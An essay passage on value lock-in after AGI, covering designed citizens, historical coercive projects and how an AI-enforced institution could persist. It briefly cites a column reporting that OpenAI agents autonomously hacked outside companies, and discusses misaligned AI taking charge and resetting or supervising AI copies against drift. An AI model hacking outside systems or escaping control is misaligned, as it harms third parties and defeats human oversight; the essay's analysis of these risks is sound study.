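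Exit is the real ability to leave and live by another vision. It requires permission, the means to travel and somewhere to go. The 5% have permission and a ship, but the 80% own all the destinations. The 80% could therefore always allow them to leave, and even pay for their fuel, without losing a single star.

Having somewhere to go also helps people who stay. The Stanford entry notes that a master's hold on people can be reduced either by curbing his power or by making them less dependent on him. If the 15% could move to a decent planet, the council would have a reason to treat them well even if few of them ever moved. Without the planet, they would have to rely on the council's kindness or on a court. Network effects also weaken exit, because a person who leaves alone loses the neighbours who made her way of life possible. And someone who grew up inside the project may never have heard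 of an alternative she might want.

### When nobody disagrees

In Forethought's essay on path-dependence, MacAskill says he thinks a dictatorship after AGI would be much more likely to rule over citizens designed to approve of it than to resemble *The Handmaid's Tale*, in which much of the population secretly dislikes the regime. Most people, he writes, think of something like the novel when they imagine a dystopian dictatorship. If citizens were designed to approve, the regime would have no rebels to watch for. The country might then have no secret police or political prisoners, so it would lack the usual signs of oppression.

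This could also happen without a dictator. Max Planck suggested that science usually advances because older scientists die and younger ones with better views replace them. MacAskill thinks moral progress may work the same way. If ordinary parents and companies could choose the preferences of every new being, they might pass on the morals of their own time, and new generations would no longer bring moral progress.

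C. S. Lewis had described something similar in *The Abolition of Man* (1943). He argued that humanity's power over nature is always a power that some people have over others. Whoever owns an aeroplane can refuse to carry passengers or can drop bombs from it, and contraception gives the living a say over who will exist. Each generation also shapes the next, which resists in turn. But if one generation learned to make its descendants exactly as it pleased, through selective breeding and a perfected psychology, everyone born later would be weaker. Later generations might inherit wonderful machines, but their ancestors would already have decided how they would use them. Only a small minority of the controlling generation would do the shaping, so the result would be the rule of "a few hundreds of men over billions upon billions of men".

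Teachers have always tried to shape the young, and Lewis is glad that the obstinacy of real mothers, nurses and children mostly defeated them. He also thinks that earlier teachers had different motives from the future "Conditioners". The teachers were bound by the morality they taught, which he calls the Tao, whereas the Conditioners would treat conscience as another thing to manufacture. They could not use their own sense of duty to decide which conscience to produce, because that sense of duty would be among the things they were deciding about. Lewis concludes that they would act on impulse, and that their subjects, even if happy, would be "artefacts" and no longer human beings.

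His argument about motives applies only to conditioners who believe in nothing, so it doesn't apply to the 80%, who sincerely believe in their vision and would submit to it themselves. It also assumes that someone who thinks values are human inventions has only impulses left to act on. Many philosophers would deny that, since a person can care steadily about her grandchildren without a theory of objective value. His argument about power does apply to the 80%, because a devout and loving generation with perfect tools would leave its descendants just as unable to disagree as a cynical one would.

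Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) treats an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation is permanently stuck in a terrible form with little or no value, as the same kind of catastrophe as extinction. Ord sorts such dystopias by whether the people living in them want them. For the kind nobody wants, the EA Forum's entry on the subject gives an example from the writer Scott Alexander, in which everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and help kill anyone who breaks either rule. Everyone hates the system, but nobody can safely be the first to stop. In an enforced dystopia, a few people want the system and impose it on the rest. In a desired dystopia, most people want it and are making a terrible mistake. Ord's examples include a world permanently committed to a single fundamentalist religion, and one in which people replace themselves with machines that cannot feel, without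 realising what they have lost.

Bostrom had earlier imagined a technologically brilliant society in which nothing was conscious. If welfare requires consciousness, such a society would contain nobody to oppress, even if its machines insisted that their lives were worth living. A desired dystopia is thus defined by the value it lacks and need not wrong any of its inhabitants.

People also disagree about which worlds count as desired dystopias. The Forum entry points out that a classical utilitarian might include a world where everyone lived as well as today's most privileged people, for ever, because far more pleasure was possible. *Longtermism and the Ethics of Intergenerational Meddling*, an essay on the same forum, imagines descendants who think the best life is lying in a pod with a simulated world and an artificial lover. It asks whether people today would be protecting something valuable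 by preventing this, or merely meddling. Disliking what contented people enjoy is not enough reason to call them victims.

### Wants that fit the circumstances

Philosophers already have a reason of this kind, drawn from much more ordinary cases. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and concludes that they are sour. Elster calls this an adaptive preference. The fox's wants shrink to fit what he can get, through a process he neither chooses nor notices. A person who deliberately trains herself to want less is different, because she chooses the change. Elster used this idea to criticise utilitarianism, asking why justice should consist in satisfying people's wants when their poverty has already determined what they want.

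In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Martha Nussbaum describes women in a dry part of Andhra Pradesh, India, who were severely malnourished and had no reliable supply of clean water. They had not protested, because they knew no other way to live and did not think of themselves as malnourished. After a government programme encouraged them to discuss their situation, they began to demand clean water, electricity and health visits. Nussbaum concludes that contentment is a poor measure of how well people are doing. She proposes a list of things that everyone should be able to do and be, including forming a conception of the good and reflecting critically on the plan of their own life.

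Such a list can insult the people it is supposed to help. In *Disability and Adaptive Preference* (2009), Elizabeth Barnes points out that many disabled people say they are happy with their lives and do not wish to be non-disabled, and that outsiders too easily dismiss this as adaptation. That mistake is less likely in Nussbaum's case, because the women changed their own views when they learned more, and their later protests are better evidence than an observer's pity.

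Designed citizens would offer no such evidence. Even if their makers showed them every other way of life, they would still approve of their own, because their makers had designed them to. Unlike the fox, they never had earlier wants that shrank. Asking them would not settle whether their agreement was real contentment or manipulation so thorough that no later experience could reveal it.

### Does making people agree wrong them?

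Creating beings who want the project's future may not oppress them. Manipulating an adult overrides wants she already has, but a being who wanted that future from her first moment had no earlier will to override. Nor can she easily complain that her makers should have made her differently, because if they had chosen otherwise, someone else would have existed instead of her. Derek Parfit named this the non-identity problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Steve Petersen argues in *The Ethics of Robot Servitude* (2007) that designing intelligent robots to want to serve human beings can be permissible. He adds that few ethical views can easily explain why even engineering willing human servants would be wrong.

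The other answer is that people can wrong someone without making her worse off. Gregory Kavka's *The Paradox of Future Individuals* (1982) describes a couple who have a child only because a slaveholder pays them to produce one. The child's life is worth living and she would not otherwise exist, but most people think the couple wrong her. Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza apply a similar judgement to artificial minds in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom* (2020). They imagine a conscious space probe whose designers made it yearn to dive into the Sun and die there while sending back data. They hold that designers owe such a being a proper sense of its own worth and the freedom to explore other values. MacAskill and Moorhouse share some of this concern, since they think digital minds might one day enjoy a kind of servitude that is still bad.

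The standards of oppression disagree here too. For Pettit, a person can be dominated without knowing or minding it, so a ruler dominates even contented subjects if he keeps the power to alter them at will. Pettit contrasts this with Niko Kolodny's view that the main evil is subordination, a ranking of one person below another that exists only if the people involved register it in some way. On Kolodny's view, subjects who thank their ruler for his restraint might count as subordinate, but those who never notice his power would not, unless he exercised or welcomed it in a way that made them register the ranking. Kolodny also holds that only individual human beings can subordinate one another, so a council or a machine could not. Even by Pettit's standard, if the makers die and nobody inherits their power, no one any longer dominates the people they designed, although Lewis would still call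 those people subjects of the dead.

Much depends on whether the designed people can change their minds. Parents who bring up a child in their faith also hope that she will keep it, but they run the risk that she won't. If the 80% gave their descendants a strong liking for the project but left them able to reconsider and reject it, they would be doing what parents have always tried to do, with better tools. But if they removed that ability so that nobody could ever object, the second answer seems better, because they would be treating a person's capacity to object as a defect to remove.

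The last people who grew up without such design would have a separate complaint, which they could voice for as long as they lived. They might have hoped that their way of life would attract someone in a later century, as neglected religions and philosophies sometimes have, but the 80% would have made that impossible.

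## What do past projects show?

Lewis's conditioners are still imaginary, but historians have closely studied many earlier movements that wanted to reorganise a whole society and had only preachers, schools, police and armies to do it. Their record could refute the claim that a dominant project *must* oppress people, since one peaceful success would be enough, but it can't prove that claim. A long list of violent projects would show only that oppression is common.

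### A crusade and a purge

In January 1208 somebody murdered a papal legate beside the Rhône. Pope Innocent III blamed the count of Toulouse and the heretics on the count's lands, and called on all Christians to attack the count and exterminate the heretics. The resulting Albigensian Crusade lasted about twenty years. History News Network's *What Are We to Make of the West's First Genocide?* calls it the first holy war to promise Christians salvation for killing other Christians.

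The crusaders reached Béziers in July 1209. Its bishop had a list of a little over 200 suspected heretics, whom the townspeople refused to hand over. The crusaders stormed the town and killed Catholics and heretics together. The legate in charge told the pope that nearly 20,000 people had died. He must have exaggerated, since modern estimates of the town's population range from 10,000 to 14,500. Even a tenth of his figure would be about ten times the number of names on the list.

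Nobody counted the dead of the whole war. General books give totals from 200,000 to a million, but there are no records from the time to support either figure. MacAskill's sources for the crusade in the *End Notes* to *What We Owe the Future* include a general study of genocide by Colin Tatz and Winton Higgins, and any total from such a book is a rough guess. MacAskill also notes that the later policies of King Louis IX of France helped to wipe out Catharism, the heresy usually associated with the region. Inquisitors were still hunting believers a century after the crusade began, so even a war of extermination had not eliminated the heresy.

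The Albigensian crusaders may have had no organised rival to destroy. The historian Mark Gregory Pegg argues in *A Most Holy War* that the Cathars never existed, and that the crusaders feared heretics who looked no different from other Christians. Other medievalists think he goes too far, and that a dissenting church did exist. If Pegg is right, the crusade is poor evidence that a universal project has to crush its competitors, because the competitor was largely imagined. It would instead point to the danger that people who believe their project has hidden enemies will see them whether or not they exist.

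The crusade also doesn't show that a faith with universal ambitions must kill. The History News Network essay denies that such slaughter is inherent in Christianity and notes that earlier popes had blessed wars between Christians without tying salvation to annihilation in this way. The Church had wanted everyone to be Christian for more than a thousand years before Innocent III.

Stalin's Great Terror of 1937 and 1938 is much better documented, because the Soviet police kept records. In July 1937 they received regional quotas totaling about 76,000 people to shoot and 193,000 to imprison. Regional officials soon asked for higher quotas. The police archives record 681,692 executions over the two years. In a 2002 article on Soviet repression statistics, the economist Michael Ellman estimated between 950,000 and 1.2 million deaths, after adding deaths in custody and allowing for gaps in the records.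 MacAskill cites this article in his endnotes, so here he relies on a specialist.

A large share of the victims had criticised nothing, whereas Popper would have expected a government with a total plan to silence its critics. The police chose many of them because they had once been prosperous peasants, or because they were Polish or German. Others had devoted their lives to the project. Nikita Khrushchev told his party in 1956 that 1,108 of the 1,966 delegates to its 1934 congress had later been arrested.

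Executions also varied widely within the Soviet Union. The archives record 1,118 in 1936, 353,074 in 1937, 328,618 in 1938 and 2,552 in 1939. The official goal was communism in all four years, and Stalin was in charge throughout, so a commitment to remaking society cannot by itself explain why executions rose more than 300-fold and then fell back. This does not refute the oppression argument, because a Soviet citizen who wanted a different future could not organise for it even in 1936 or 1939. The Terror also shows that a government nobody can restrain may do far more harm than its project requires.

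### Moving the farmers of Tanzania

Julius Nyerere, who led Tanzania to independence in 1961, did not want to kill anyone. He governed more than 120 ethnic groups, and nearly 95% of the population lived in the countryside, mostly in scattered hamlets. His policy of *ujamaa*, roughly "familyhood", was to bring rural people together in villages where they would farm partly in common and the state could provide schools, clean water and clinics.

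Tanzania's villagization campaign began mainly with persuasion and inducements. By 1973 only about two million people, some 15% of the population, lived in ujamaa villages, and that November Nyerere announced that living in a village was now an order. But Carlitz, Morjaria and colleagues (2022), in *State-Building in a Diverse Society*, date compulsion from the end of 1969, when the government set a 1976 target for settling everyone but left the methods to local officials. Henry Mapolu's *Tanzania* dates the drive to cover the whole mainland countryside to 1973–74.

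The political scientist James C. Scott writes in *Seeing Like a State* (1998) that the campaign moved at least five million people between 1973 and 1976. Carlitz and colleagues report that over 80% of rural people lived in registered villages by the end of 1976. This is more than the number who were moved, because some farmers already lived in populous villages. Most families moved less than eight kilometres and few resisted violently, but in some places officials burned or pulled down houses so that nobody could return.

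Scott thinks the worst disasters of state planning combine four conditions. The first is an administrative urge to rearrange people and nature so that officials can count, tax and supervise them, which in Tanzania meant houses in rows along a road. The second is what Scott calls high modernism, an excessive confidence that experts can redesign ordinary life on scientific lines. Neither does much damage alone, since most modern states collect censuses and employ confident planners. They become dangerous when combined with the third condition, an authoritarian state willing to use force to carry out the plans, and the fourth, a society too weak to resist. Tanzania had only one legal party from the 1960s. The government also took power from the traditional chiefs and elders, and a 1975 law replaced the farmers' cooperatives with village governments.

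The farmers, who knew things about the land that the planners did not, had spread their fields over different soils and moved on when the soil was exhausted. Scott reports that about 60% of the new villages stood on semi-arid land that could not support permanent farming, so people had to walk long distances to usable plots. Between 1973 and 1975 the country had to import huge amounts of food, and Nyerere remarked that the money would have bought a cow for every family. But severe drought struck in the same years, and officials used drought relief to draw people into villages, so no one can say exactly how much of the shortage resettlement caused. In an earlier thesis, Philip Osafo-Kwaako, a co-author of the Carlitz study, found more schooling and better public services but lower consumption in the areas that had been villagised most.

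The farming plan failed, and the government repealed the village law in 1982, after a war with Uganda and a debt crisis had added to its troubles. The schools had a more lasting effect. From 1968, primary pupils studied political education, a new subject that taught them to put the nation before the tribe. Carlitz and colleagues compared Tanzanians who were of primary-school age during the policy with people slightly too old or too young to have been in primary school then, and checked whether the gap between the two groups was wider in districts with more villagisation.

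Surveys about two decades after the villagisation policy ended found stronger national feeling, as opposed to ethnic feeling, where villagisation had been more extensive. Among people who had been of school age at the time, one standard deviation more villagisation went with 0.23 standard deviations more national feeling. A standard deviation is a unit based on how widely districts or people differ. The same increase in villagisation also made the men in this group 6.1 percentage points more likely to marry outside their ethnic group. This generation was also more willing to approve of one-party rule and less inclined to demand that governments answer to voters.

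Schooling in Tanzania's planned villages is a mild, real example of a project that changed the next generation's attitudes instead of forcing people to comply. The method separates the effect of this schooling from older differences between districts fairly well, although the data record only where people live now, not where they grew up. It is less clear whether anyone was wronged. Few would call a man oppressed because his schooling left him more willing to marry outside his ethnic group, and many Tanzanians are proud of having avoided their neighbours' ethnic wars. Pettit would worry more that people also learned not to demand accountability, because this leaves them with less protection against whoever rules next.

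Scott chose his cases because they went badly, so his book cannot show how often the four conditions occur together without disaster. His third condition already includes coercion, so he explains why forced schemes fail so badly but not why a well-meaning planner turns to force. Nyerere's case is more useful than Scott's theory for answering that. He wanted everyone in villages, but by 1973 only two million people had moved. Most had not, and he was unwilling to settle for those who had.

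### Vaccinating the last villages

The campaign against smallpox also had to reach nearly everywhere, but it required very little of people. The World Health Organization (WHO) intensified it in 1967, and independent experts certified its success in December 1979. The disease had killed roughly three in ten of those who caught its main form, and hardly anyone wanted it to continue. The campaign should therefore have been a good candidate for a worldwide project that could do without coercion.

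The campaign to eradicate smallpox mostly avoided force. Nepali Times reports that forced vaccination was uncommon in South Asia and worldwide. *Multifaceted contributions*, a study of health workers in the Indian campaign, stresses how carefully they dealt with communities and how often they hired local people. But the historian Paul Greenough showed in 1995 that in the campaign's last stages, between 1973 and 1975, American epidemiologists working for the WHO in South Asia intimidated local health officials and sometimes used force to contain outbreaks.

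Lawrence Brilliant, an American doctor in the programme, described a night raid on the home of Mohan Singh, a leader of the Ho people in Bihar. Police and doctors held Singh down while a vaccinator jabbed his arm. Singh said afterwards that only God decides who falls ill and that it was his duty to accept this. By the definition used here, he was a dissenter with a considered view that the campaign overrode.

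This happened despite the programme's limited aim because the aim was still absolute. A programme to reduce smallpox can leave alone a household that refuses vaccination, but eradication requires stopping every chain of infection. Near the end, when workers found a case, they vaccinated the people around it, and each refusal could keep the virus alive. The pressure on any one household therefore rose as the disease became rarer. A project can make narrow demands and still depend on everybody, like the faith that fails if one village abstains.

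Greenough concluded that intimidation worked in the short run but caused resentment, and may have turned people against later vaccination campaigns. The resentment had other causes too. According to California Healthline, India's coercive family planning programme had made people wary of health workers before any vaccinator arrived. Nobody knows whether the campaign could have finished without force. Persuasion alone might have taken a few more months, during which more people would have caught the disease.

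The rule "use force only to protect others" restrains a project only if both sides roughly agree on what counts as harm. One defence of the raid is that Singh's refusal endangered his neighbours, whereas a Cathar's prayers endangered no one. Innocent III would have disagreed about the Cathar, because he thought heretics led other people to eternal damnation, which is much worse than smallpox. People with very different beliefs can come close to agreeing about the harm of infection, because they can watch it spread. The smallpox campaign also ended when the disease did, and Singh was free to go on believing what he liked.

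### Communities that people could leave

Some projects have governed nearly every part of their members' lives without coercion. In the nineteenth-century United States, thousands of people joined communes that regulated their work, property and sometimes marriage. Most of these communities failed quickly. New Harmony, which the industrialist Robert Owen opened in Indiana in 1825, attracted perhaps 800 settlers in its first months but had collapsed by 1827.

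In a 2000 study of 200 nineteenth-century communes, the anthropologist Richard Sosis found that 39% of the religious ones still existed after twenty years, compared with 6% of the secular ones. Sosis and Bressler (2003), in *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, then studied 83 communes for which they could find out what members had to do or give up, such as alcohol, meat or contact with outsiders. The religious communes made more than twice as many demands as the secular ones. Religious communes that demanded more tended to last longer, but there was no such pattern among the secular communes.

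Sosis explains demanding rituals as a signal of commitment. In a commune that shares everything, a lazy person can live off the others, so members need to know who is committed. Someone who doesn't believe has little reason to spend hours in prayer or give up tobacco, so anyone who does is probably sincere. In *Why aren't we all hutterites?*, he considers how individuals come to make these short-term sacrifices. The Hutterites are a Christian group who hold property in common on farms in western North America.

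The statistics are weaker than they look. People who join a strict commune are probably more devoted to begin with, and the rules may keep out the half-hearted without making anyone more loyal. Bader, Mencken and Parker (2006), in *Where Have All the Communes Gone?*, object that earlier studies mostly compared religion and survival without controlling for anything else. Among 454 modern American communes, they found that the number of members, ownership of the land and the commune's age had significant direct effects on survival from 1995 onwards, but religion did not. Modern communes may differ from those of the 1840s, so this does not overturn Sosis's result, but it suggests that a secular project with enough members and its own land can last too.

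The kibbutzim, the collective settlements of Israel, are the largest secular example. At their height, around the founding of the state in 1948, about 7% of the country's Jewish population lived in them. The share has been closer to 2% in recent decades, and most kibbutzim have given up equal pay. The economist Ran Abramitzky found that more educated and skilled members were more likely to leave, since they could earn more elsewhere. They were free to go, but he argues that common ownership discouraged them because they could not take a share of the property with them.

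Kibbutz members consented to the project, but some kibbutzim farm land that belonged to Palestinian villages before the 1948 war, and the villagers had not agreed to this. A project can therefore be voluntary for everyone who takes part and still coerce people outside it.

Size doesn't seem to have held these communities back, as Bader and colleagues found that size affected survival. They stayed small mainly because few people want to live that way, and those who stop wanting to can leave. The demands that keep out free riders also keep out people who are only moderately enthusiastic. Children are also a difficulty, because they are born into the community and may not share their parents' convictions. The Oneida community in New York, which practised group marriage, had about 300 members at its largest and gave up communal living in 1881, partly because its younger generation had lost interest.

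The Hutterites have grown from roughly 400 communal settlers in the 1870s to around 50,000 people, chiefly because they have many children and most of those children stay. When a colony gets too big for its members to know one another, it splits. After a century and a half of steady growth, the Hutterites are still a tiny fraction of one per cent of humanity.

Early Christianity grew much larger without state support. The sociologist Rodney Stark estimated that 1,000 Christians in the year 40 could have become about 6.3 million by 300, around a tenth of the Roman Empire, if their numbers rose by 40% a decade. His starting figure is a guess, but the calculation shows that a demanding faith can reach millions by spreading at a modest pace through friends and families. Christianity became the religion of nearly everyone only after emperors favoured it and, after 380, began to outlaw its rivals.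 The closest thing to a large voluntary success had therefore grown to that size without needing coercion, but became coercive once it had the means.

### What went with coercion

*On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)*, another Crooked Timber post, complains that MacAskill mentions rulers like Pol Pot and Innocent III but takes little interest in social institutions and the violence within them. The complaint is fair in these cases, because the power of a project's opponents predicts its behaviour better than its ideals do.

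Whether a project needed everyone in its territory to take part predicts its use of force better than the size of that territory does. The Albigensian Crusade covered only part of what is now southern France and was merciless, while the smallpox campaign covered the world and used force in some places. Innocent III and Nyerere wanted everyone to comply, as did the smallpox vaccinators at the end of their campaign. A commune needs only its own members, so it can let other people refuse.

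Coercion seems to have gone further and lasted longer where opponents could not fight back. India's government took its family planning campaign much further after it suspended civil liberties in 1975, and sterilised millions of people, many under pressure. It lost the 1977 election partly because of the sterilisations. Tanzanian farmers had no second party to vote for, so the policy there continued until the money ran out. Soviet citizens had no competitive elections and no lawful way to organise against the police.

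The freedom to leave follows a similar pattern. People could leave Oneida or a kibbutz, though they gave something up, whereas most Soviet collective farmers did not have the internal passport they needed to move to a city. But closed exits are partly a *result* of coercion. A government that expects people to flee has a reason to close the border, just as one that expects to lose an election has a reason not to hold it. There are few cases, and these features usually appear together, so nobody can separate their effects. The Indian example at least shows that the ability to resist can matter after coercion has begun.

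These cases are also a biased sample. Historians write more about massacres than about movements that persuaded some people and faded away, and a project that succeeds without a fight may come to look like ordinary social change. Estimating how often dominant projects oppress people would require a list of every serious attempt, drawn up before anyone knew how each one ended, and no such list exists.

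Only the project against a virus had global reach, and none of the projects could reliably make its values outlive its rulers. Stalin died in 1953, and his successor denounced him three years later. Forethought's essay on path-dependence argues that such reversals may be a poor guide to the future, since they happened because rulers were mortal and could not choose what the next generation would value. Past violence may also be a poor guide. Stalin's government wanted the peasants' grain to pay for factories, and Nyerere wanted farmers to produce a surplus. A project with machines to do its work would not need dissenters' labour, which would remove one old motive for coercing them but also one of their few sources of bargaining power.

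## Could one project's dominance be made permanent, and would a single AGI project do it?

The fifth premise of the oppression argument is that a project might hold power permanently, which no government has come close to doing. Hitler's thousand-year Reich lasted twelve years, and the Aztec empire lasted about a century before Spanish invaders and their local allies conquered it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman mention both cases but think past failures are weak evidence about the future, because AGI would remove most of the weaknesses that brought those governments down.

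### How an institution could last for millions of years

The argument requires AI that can match people at every task, but not superintelligence. Suppose the 80% in the earlier example want an institution that will keep devoting every reachable resource to their one kind of life long after they are dead.

The 80% would first have to record what they want in enough detail. Writing is a poor way to do this. The Bible still influences billions of people, but nobody can ask the people who wrote it about embryo research. An AGI could question the 80% about thousands of borderline cases, and computers could copy its digital memory exactly. If computers can ever run detailed copies of human brains, some of the 80% could store their own minds for later generations to consult.

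Digital files develop errors, but standard methods can repair them. Suppose the institution keeps several copies, each with a 1% chance of getting a given bit wrong between inspections. Each inspection resets the bit to the majority value. With three copies, the majority is wrong about 0.03% of the time. With five it is wrong about 0.001% of the time, and with eleven about once in two billion. This assumes that the copies fail independently. An earthquake could ruin every copy in one building, so the institution would spread them across the Earth and later across space. Only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack could then destroy them all.

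Somebody must also carry out the recorded wishes. Past rulers depended on soldiers and officials who also wanted other things, such as money, status and staying alive. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expect AI systems to take over this work. For that, the 80% would need to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals their makers intend. This is called the alignment problem, and nobody has solved it. According to a Townhall opinion column, *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026), agents built by OpenAI autonomously hacked outside companies in July 2026.

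But the 80% would only need to solve an easier version of the problem. Their AI systems would not have to be smarter than people. They could also be slow and expensive, because a dominant institution could ban faster competitors. Its engineers could spend decades testing each system in simulated emergencies and learning to read its internal workings. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think people could probably solve this version, given enough time. If nobody solves it before AGI is in wide use, they expect misaligned AI systems to end up in charge, so failure would probably not bring back ordinary politics.

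A loyal AI might not stay loyal, because it has to learn about the world to be useful, and learning may change its goals, as often happens with people. The institution could guard against this by keeping an untouched copy of the original AI. Suppose that after ten thousand years its machines have to decide whether some new kind of mind counts as living the approved life. The institution could start a hundred fresh copies of the original, give each the facts in a different order, and let them discuss the answer. If the copies disagreed depending on which argument they had heard first, the institution would know not to trust them on this question. It could also reset its working AIs often and have less experienced copies supervise them.

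Some questions might unsettle every copy of the AGI. An institution that feared this enough could choose a tolerable answer and keep its machines away from the troublesome argument. It might stop all philosophical research, or even all technological progress. A government with completely reliable machines would have little reason to censor anyone, since talk could not threaten it. But a government that feared a good argument might corrupt its machines would have a motive to suppress that argument everywhere.

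There may be an exception if careful thought eventually leads everyone to the same values, because an institution could then keep different values only by refusing to think carefully.

Finally, the institution would have to survive disasters and enemies. A large asteroid impact or volcanic eruption threatens people mostly because dust blocks the sunlight that crops need. Machines running on nuclear power could keep operating until the dust cleared.

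Human enemies would be harder to deal with, but the institution could watch everyone. In 2022, renting eight advanced AI chips, which together do roughly as much computing as a human brain, cost about $10 an hour. At that price, a full-time AI guard for each of eight billion people would cost about $700 trillion a year, around six times what the world economy produces. But the price of computing has historically fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade. Even at the slow end of that range, the guards would cost under $20 trillion a year after twenty years, and AGI might make the economy much larger.

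Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think a dominant institution could probably manage with far less. It would have to stop others from building weapons that could threaten it and from founding an independent power in space. If it had already claimed every reachable star system, it could ignore departing ships. It might also let its citizens vote to change its policies, since it could prevent a revolution without forbidding reform. So a very stable order need not be a tyranny, but its founders would decide whether it was one.

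### Feasible does not mean likely

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman discuss what people could build, but do not estimate whether anyone will. Perhaps hardly anyone would create an institution that they could not alter if they changed their mind. Finnveden et al. also do not claim that stability would need elaborate precautions. If people stopped ageing, no major technologies remained to be invented, and AI served every set of values equally well, values might stabilize without anyone planning it.

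They are fairly confident that an institution could preserve its founders' values in storage and, once dominant, defend itself. They are less sure about alignment and drift, because they can't show they have thought of every way a mind might change. A few million years on Earth is the easiest case, since a society willing to stagnate would have little to learn. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years.

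The argument also assumes that someone is already dominant, or that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to create such an institution. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman regard agreement as a bigger obstacle than cost. But AGI might make agreement easier, because rivals who distrust each other could design an AI to represent a compromise and give it the weapons to enforce that compromise. MacAskill and Moorhouse add in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that a treaty enforced this way could remain in force even if both sides came to regret it. They would then have locked themselves in, without either side oppressing the other.

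Many people might want at least some stability. Some past dictators seem to have wanted their influence to last. A libertarian might want a permanent ban on interfering with other people's freedom, and almost everyone might want a permanent ban on weapons that could end civilisation. If AGI sped up technological and political change, rulers might live through several centuries' worth of wars and coups, so even those who cared only about themselves would want stability for their own protection.

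### Other ways for values to last

Forethought's essay on path-dependence adds several mechanisms, some of which need no single institution. One is immortality. MacAskill imagines Stalin in the 1950s uploading his mind, or training an AI to closely imitate him, and filling the army, the police and the Politburo with copies of himself. No successor could then have denounced him three years after his death, as Khrushchev did.

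It isn't clear how much difference a longer life would make by itself. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg indicating that the average dictator would last only four years longer if ageing stopped. Presumably most lose power in some other way before they grow old. A dictator who didn't age could still be overthrown by his generals, unless they were copies of him. However, the economist Bryan Caplan thinks that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China.

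Rulers who did die could design successors who shared their values, whether or not that wrongs the successors. People could also make their own values permanent. A religious believer might alter her brain so that no evidence could shake her faith and she would never want to reverse the change. A private citizen who did this would affect only herself, but a ruler who was going to govern for a million years could affect everyone.

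Other mechanisms would reduce the shocks that upset established orders. Inventions such as agriculture and the printing press changed which values flourished, but such changes would stop at technological maturity, when people have invented everything important that can be invented. Conquest might also stop if star systems are much easier to hold than to take, a condition military writers call defence-dominance. Each group could then keep whatever it claimed first. The 5% would be safe in a star system they already held, but would have no hope of taking one that the 80% had claimed before them.

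MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century. Variance measures how widely possible outcomes are spread around their average. If the only two possible futures were worth 0 and 100, and each were equally likely today, shifting the odds to about 79 to 21 in either direction would reduce the variance by a third. So even if his estimate is right, the future could still be quite uncertain in 2100. He attributes most of the fall to causes other than human extinction or AI systems taking power from humanity. His estimate is a personal judgement rather than the output of a model.

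### Lock-in escape velocity

A group could start making its rule permanent before it had all the technology that permanence requires. MacAskill imagines the leaders of a world government who are very likely to keep power for 10 years. They use those years to make themselves very likely to last another 20, and then use the 20 to do the same for another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

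Whether such a government lasts indefinitely depends on how fast its risk of losing power falls. Suppose its first term lasts 10 years, each later term is twice as long as the one before, and it has a 90% chance of surviving each term. Its chance of surviving ten terms, or 10,230 years, is 0.9¹⁰, about 35%. After twenty terms, about 10.5 million years, the chance is 12%, and it keeps falling towards zero. This happens even though its risk per year becomes much smaller. By the tenth term, a 10% risk is spread over 5,120 years instead of 10.

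If the risk halves with each term, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the chance of survival is 90% after the first term and 85.5% after the second. It levels off at about 81%, which is the government's chance of lasting forever. About half of the total risk falls in the first ten years. Longer terms are therefore not enough, because the risk per term must also fall fast enough for the sum of all future risks to stay finite.

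A slower fall in risk might still be enough for practical purposes. If the risk is 10% in the first term, half of that in the second, a third of it in the third and so on, the chance of survival tends to zero, but so slowly that it is still about 69% after 10.5 million years. Such a government would never be secure forever, but it could easily meet the definition of value lock-in, which requires only that the values last for millions of years.

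These numbers are invented, and a government does not become safer just because time passes. For the risk to keep falling, each term would have to bring better surveillance, more reliable AI or weaker rivals. Doubling the length of a term also gives unforeseen dangers twice as long to occur. But several of the mechanisms above would reduce risk permanently. For example, a government that has eliminated its last rival does not have to do it again.

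The values themselves could also become fixed gradually. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that a group might first stabilize society in other ways while it decided what it wanted, and become surer of its values over hundreds of years. There might be no identifiable day on which lock-in happened, so dissenters who waited for one before objecting might be too late. MacAskill suggests the process could already have started. The founders of the United States wrote liberal ideas into a constitution that has lasted, in modified form, for more than two centuries. If the United States reaches superintelligence first and builds AI-enforced institutions on those ideas, the founders will have shaped the very long-term future without knowing that such machines were possible.

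### What might keep the world changing

History has changed constantly so far, and sceptics about lock-in expect it to keep changing. MacAskill replies in the same essay that a roulette wheel is unpredictable while it spins, but the ball always comes to rest. The comparison shows that long-running change can stop, but not that historical change will. A roulette wheel slows down because of friction, and the dispute is about whether anything is slowing history down.

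In *Weak point in “most important century”* (2021), Holden Karnofsky calls lock-in one of the least developed parts of his essay series' argument that this century might be the most important in human history. Past rulers could not freeze their societies, he writes, because they died, new generations replaced old ones, governments could not monitor everything, and natural events upset their plans. Many governments also wanted to improve things rather than keep them as they were. He thinks technology could weaken all of these factors. If people lived as software, whoever controlled the computers could watch everything and reset anything that changed.

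Karnofsky also argues that lock-in becomes more likely over time, because a society that has avoided it might still choose it later and may then never get out. If an open society had a 0.1% chance of choosing lock-in each year, it would have a 63% chance of doing so within 1,000 years and more than a 99% chance within 5,000. But this argument works only if the yearly chance does not shrink towards zero. People who valued openness might make lock-in steadily harder to choose, just as a dictator might do with rebellion.

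Karnofsky thinks technology is less likely to remove competition between societies than any other source of change. However firmly a government controls its own people, another government may attack it. The blog Overcoming Bias had criticised his earlier essays on this point. He suggests several ways that military competition might end. The first country with advanced AI might pull so far ahead that nobody could challenge it. The major powers might divide the galaxy and agree to leave each other alone. Or space settlements might be easy to defend.

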